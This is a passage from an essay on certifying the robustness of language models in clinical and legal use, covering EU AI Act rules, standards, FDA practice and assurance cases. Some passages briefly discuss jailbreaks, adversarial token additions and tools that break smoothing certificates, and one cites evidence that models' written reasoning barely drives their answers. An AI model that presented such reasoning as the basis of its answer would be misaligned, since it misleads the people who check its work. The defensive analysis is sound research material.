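Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide this text from users. Random sampling can still certify such a system if the reasoning settings stay the same, but a proof through the network would have to cover every possible line of reasoning. Checking the reasoning is a poor substitute for checking the answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that corrupting the reasoning of 14 models left their accuracy on four medical benchmarks almost unchanged, so the answers apparently didn't depend much on it.

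Tools give an attacker another way to influence the model, because a certificate for changes to a patient's message doesn't cover changes to the web page or drug database that the model consults. The smoothing proof relies on hiding the words an attacker changed, so a tool can break it by retrieving the original message. If a model can send an email or place an order, a filter that reads only its final answer runs too late to stop these actions.

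A certificate that relied on one version of an LLM judge does not carry over to a new version, even if the certified model is unchanged. Schwinn and colleagues warn that a new version of a proprietary judge can drastically alter the measured robustness.

Recertifying doesn't always mean starting again. *GenOS* proposes attaching a certificate to each replacement of a prompt, model, tool or agent, with error bounds that add up across the parts of a system. A clinic could use similar arithmetic for its triage model:

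$$\Pr[\text{new wrong}] \le \Pr[\text{old wrong}] + \Pr[\text{answers differ and new wrong}]$$

Suppose doctors found no errors in 300 answers from the old model, which bounds its error rate at 1.0% with 95% confidence. After an update, the clinic runs both versions on 3,000 fresh messages of the same kind, and the triage levels always match. This bounds the rate at which the versions disagree at 0.1%, so the new model's error rate is at most 1.1%. The confidence falls to 90%, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. Doctors don't have to read the 3,000 answers, and if some triage levels differed, they would need to judge only those cases. But the clinic needs to know when the model is updated, and it needs the old model or its saved answers for comparison.

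### Do certificates create false confidence?

Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, because a buyer who hears that a model is "guaranteed" may neglect other safeguards. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think complacency could outweigh the benefit. Their evidence is mostly an analogy with data privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees to appear more protective than they are. They call for research on how people understand such claims. The danger is plausible, but they don't measure it. The risk also depends on how sellers describe a certificate, so this argument counts more against careless marketing than against certification.

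Mangal and colleagues had argued for certificates two years earlier. One of their two main claims was that certificates end the cycle of defences being published and then broken, because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. This remains true for language models inside the certified set. With erase-and-check, for example, no addition of up to 20 tokens can hide a request that the detector would flag without them.

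Attackers can make changes that fall outside the set a certificate covers. With images, an attacker often has to keep the changes small so that people don't notice them, but someone typing a jailbreak into a chatbot has nobody to hide the changes from. Schwinn and colleagues observe that attacks on LLMs usually have no limit on how much of the text they alter. A certificate that covers short additions therefore ends the cycle of attack and defense only for those additions. Small radii may be more relevant when a lawyer edits a contract that the other side will read, because the lawyer has a reason to keep the edits inconspicuous.

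The other claim, that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, is convincing for images, since a change too small to see should never alter a diagnosis. But a minimum radius in tokens is the wrong requirement for clinical questions, because replacing one token can change the right answer. Mangal and colleagues' theorem linking verified robust accuracy to accuracy under attack assumes that inputs with different right answers are at least twice the radius apart, and they say that robustness and accuracy conflict without this separation. The simvastatin and rosuvastatin questions are one token apart, so the radius could be at most half a token, which covers no replacement.

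The idea works better for changes that specialists agree are harmless, such as stray spaces or brand names from an approved list. Gourabathina and colleagues found that models can fail even on stray spaces. A clinic can reasonably refuse to buy a triage system that does. It can also remove extra spaces and convert brand names to generic ones before the model reads the message.

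## Do laws, regulators and standards ask for formal guarantees?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't require anyone to prove that they are. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has the full text of the rule. The Act defines high-risk systems mostly by their purpose, and they include software that triages emergency patients and tools that help judges research the law. Medical devices that contain AI also count if device law requires an outside body to assess them. A law firm's own research tool generally doesn't count, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to the lawyer's question about the limitation period.

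Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. The systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

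Article 15 does not set any of the terms that a certificate has to state, such as the inputs it covers or the confidence level. The provider of a triage model could argue that it had met the requirement with either a proof or a test on a few hundred misspelt messages.

Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested it against. Suppose a system gets 291 of 300 randomly chosen test cases right. Its measured accuracy is 97%, but we can say with 95% confidence only that its true accuracy is at least 94.8%. Article 15 doesn't specify which of the two numbers providers should state.

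"As resilient as possible" could be stricter than it sounds. Converting brand names to generic ones takes almost no effort, so a provider that skipped this step would struggle to claim it had done everything possible. Whether regulators will read the phrase that way depends largely on the technical standards.

### The missing robustness standard

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver, by 31 August 2025, standards on ten subjects, four of which matter most here.

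| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | published in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | open to public comment since May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | project begun in August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | project begun in August 2026 |

DIN, the German standards institute, gives the date for robustness on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework* and the date for accuracy on a matching page. It had earlier listed the two subjects as a single project, begun in May 2025, so the drafters may already have some work to build on. The separate robustness project still began 11 months after the deadline for the finished standard. The cybersecurity dates come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

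CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents a published standard on how a company organises, documents and controls its work on AI systems. The standard supports compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which it applies as a harmonised standard. Like ISO 9001, it sets requirements for the organisation, so a company could comply fully and still sell a model whose advice changes when a stray space is added to the input.

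The European Commission devoted four paragraphs of its request to accuracy and two sentences to robustness. It assigned errors and inconsistencies to the robustness standard and adversarial examples to the cybersecurity standard. A perturbation set that contained both a patient's typing errors and an attacker's edits would therefore fall under both standards.

The request also limits what the standards are likely to demand. They must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission says does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. Proofs through an LLM and certified radii of two tokens are still at that stage, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval dates from 1934. The Commission wants objective criteria and test methods, so requiring a confidence bound with every reported error rate would be compatible with its request.

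In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, citing late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group.

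Systems already on the market have longer to comply. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a triage system in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council do not say in their explanation of this rule whether replacing the underlying LLM counts as such a change. It should, because a new model invalidates most certificates and test results.

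### A standard for formal methods

One international series of standards, ISO/IEC 24029, does deal with proofs. It covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists it among the published standards. Part 2 sets out a methodology for using formal methods, the kind of mathematical verification that bound propagation and solvers provide. Part 3 sets out one for statistical methods and was still a draft in February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026).

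Part 2 can in principle apply to an LLM because an LLM is a neural network, but no method yet produces useful bounds through a whole model, even one the size of GPT-2. Most of the drafting also took place before chatbots became widespread. BSI's *Draft BS ENISO/IEC 24029-2* (2022), the British version of the draft, came out four months before ChatGPT. Part 3 looks more useful for language models because the size of the network doesn't affect a bound computed from random samples.

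Neither part is mandatory in Europe. CEN and CENELEC may base harmonised standards on international ones, but only where these fit the purpose of the AI Act. Portail Qualité also lists a draft standard, ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of natural language processing systems, which is closer to what a hospital would want to know about a chatbot.

### What the FDA asks of medical devices

In August 2026 the FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that this paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions, and the public can respond until 19 October 2026.

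*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA's main concern. The agency usually relies on extensive tests over a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but generative AI may have too large a range of both for such tests to be practical. This concern is only partly right, because the number of random samples needed to bound the failure rate doesn't depend on the size of the range. Predicting what patients will ask and finding doctors to judge the answers are harder problems.

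The FDA suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A device would go through benchmark tests, then confirmation in a clinical setting. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, expectations would depend on how much the device's output matters clinically and how independently it acts.

The comparison with doctors is limited, although no one has a formal guarantee for a doctor either. An exam is informative about a person partly because someone who knows the right treatment will usually still know it when the question changes slightly. Models are less dependable in this respect, as Bedi and colleagues found when they altered exam questions. A model's blind spot can also affect more patients than a doctor's, because it is present at every hospital that uses the model.

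### Has the FDA authorised a device based on a language model?

The FDA has probably cleared one LLM-enabled medical device, although sources disagree. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance in June 2026 for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing LLMs. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an article by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that, according to the FDA's database, the agency cleared the software on 23 December 2025 for insulin management in adults.

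By contrast, MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after the August discussion paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and says none appears to be generative. The disagreement may partly come from how people classify UpDoc. The FDA cleared the product, but the claim to be first comes from the company.

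IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, another consultancy's account, describes a device with two separate parts. One converses with patients and logs their blood glucose, meals and symptoms. The other carries out dosing instructions that a physician has defined. If that account is right, the language model doesn't choose the dose, and the safety of the device rests largely on a fixed rule outside the model. The weak point is the number that passes between the two parts. If a patient reports a glucose level of 108 and the model logs 180, the rule will give the dose for 180.

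Clearance also differs from a certificate. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This comparison with an existing product sets no absolute limit on the failure rate.

Some products reach patients with less evidence than that. According to Innolitics, Limbic sells Unpacked, a generative AI device, without FDA authorisation through an FDA pilot called TEMPO. Limbic collects evidence while patients use the device and can later submit that evidence in an application.

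### Changes after clearance

The FDA can authorise updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. For an LLM, one of those tests could compare the old and new versions on fresh messages. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 12 had records that mentioned such a plan, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

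This works only for changes the manufacturer controls. Many medical products will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. Katten notes that manufacturers may have to monitor that model as well as their own.

The FDA also asks about master files, which would let a foundation model's developer give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to. In principle, such a file could contain verification results that can only be produced with access to the model's weights. But a file would not authorise any medical use of the model (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself.

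### Lawyers certify with their signature

In American legal practice, the lawyer who uses an AI tool is responsible for checking its output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing duty of competence to generative AI, and how thoroughly lawyers must check depends on the tool and the task. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

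None of these rules mentions a guarantee from the software. A guarantee could still affect how much checking is reasonable, because Opinion 512 allows less checking when the lawyer has good grounds to rely on a tool for a particular task. An automatic citation check would give the lawyer good grounds to rely on it to confirm that a case exists, but not to determine whether the case supports the argument.

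### What auditors examine

When a vendor says that its AI is "certified", it often means that an auditor has examined how the company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for that management, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit it. Amazon Web Services, for example, announced in November 2024 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for services including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to LLMs. Even if the company's claim is accurate, the certification does not show whether a model on Bedrock gives the same answer to two wordings of the simvastatin question.

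Legally required audits can have a similar focus. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create, and to pay for independent audits of whether they have met these duties. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, these assessments and audits are the starting point for examining AI systems built into such platforms.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, in force since 2023, is an exception because it requires auditors to measure outputs. They calculate the share of each demographic group that the tool selects, then divide it by the highest share for any group. If the tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. An audit of a triage system could work the same way, with the rate of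 missed emergencies in place of the selection rate. To count as a certificate, it would also need a sample size and an error limit.

### Drugs and aircraft

Regulators have long approved dangerous things without proof that they are safe for everyone. A drug trial, for example, compares average outcomes in a sample of patients. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one person in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of 1,500 trial participants will have it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after approval.

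Drug trials use the same statistics as a certified error rate and can also miss rare failures. But they have two advantages over tests of an LLM's answers. The tablet sold next year contains the same substance as the one in the trial, whereas a model may be replaced sooner. A trial also measures what happens to patients, so it doesn't need a checker to judge answers. A hospital could run a similar trial of a triage tool by assigning only some clinics to use it. The result would reflect the nurses and the workflow as well as the model, but it would only be an average.

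Aviation authorities set much stricter targets. Guidance for large airliners sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Engineers can instead analyse the design. If either of two pumps can do a job, and each fails independently about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so aviation authorities don't assign it a failure rate. Under the DO-178C standard, developers trace each requirement to the code and its tests, with more rigour for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. A supplement, DO-333, accepts formal proofs as evidence in place of some tests, but doesn't require them.

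Very little of this carries over to an LLM. Its developers can't trace a requirement such as "never call simvastatin and clarithromycin safe together" to particular weights. The agreement between GPT-4o and Claude on legal questions also suggests that a second model isn't an independent backup in the way a second pump is. Article 15 names technical redundancy as one way to achieve robustness, but a fixed rule or a person will be a more useful backup than another LLM.

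### An assurance case for a pharmacy tool

Where no single method is enough, engineers write an assurance case, an argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. Makers of health software for the NHS in England have to write a clinical safety case, and the FDA has recommended assurance cases for infusion pumps since 2014.

For example, a tool might tell pharmacists whether two drugs are safe together. An LLM extracts the two names from the question, a table supplies the answer, and the screen shows both names beside the answer. If the pair isn't in the table, the tool gives no answer. The main claim could be that, for pairs in the table, fewer than one answer in 5,000 is about the wrong drugs without the pharmacist noticing.

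| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The table is right | two pharmacists check every entry separately | published guidance is correct and current |
| Answers come only from the table | engineers review or formally verify the code | the hospital runs the version they examined |
| The LLM extracts the wrong drugs in at most 0.1% of answers | no errors in 3,000 fresh questions | future questions resemble past ones |
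| Pharmacists miss at most 16.4% of wrong extractions | they notice 90 of 100 planted errors | real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones |
| The hospital will detect a decline | staff check 300 random answers every week | staff recognise a wrong extraction |

The two percentages are upper bounds at 95% confidence. Multiplying them gives the rate of wrong extractions that nobody notices:

$$0.001 \times 0.164 = 0.000164$$

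This is about one in 6,100, which meets the target. The confidence falls to 90% because either bound could be wrong. The weekly check is much less sensitive. If wrong extractions rose to 1% of answers, the check would find at least one wrong extraction in 95% of weeks, but it could miss a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% for a long time.

The guaranteed rate depends heavily on the assumption about planted errors. People also confuse the names of hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. If the LLM's remaining errors are mostly of this kind, pharmacists may miss nearly all of them, and the guaranteed rate goes back up to one in 1,000. The planted errors therefore have to include pairs like this one. The case also doesn't cover doses, kidney function or a third drug, and the screen should display a notice that a pharmacist has to consider those separately.

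A well-organised argument can also persuade people of something false. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The hospital should therefore give the pharmacy case to someone who did not help write it, and ask them to find a question that makes the tool fail.
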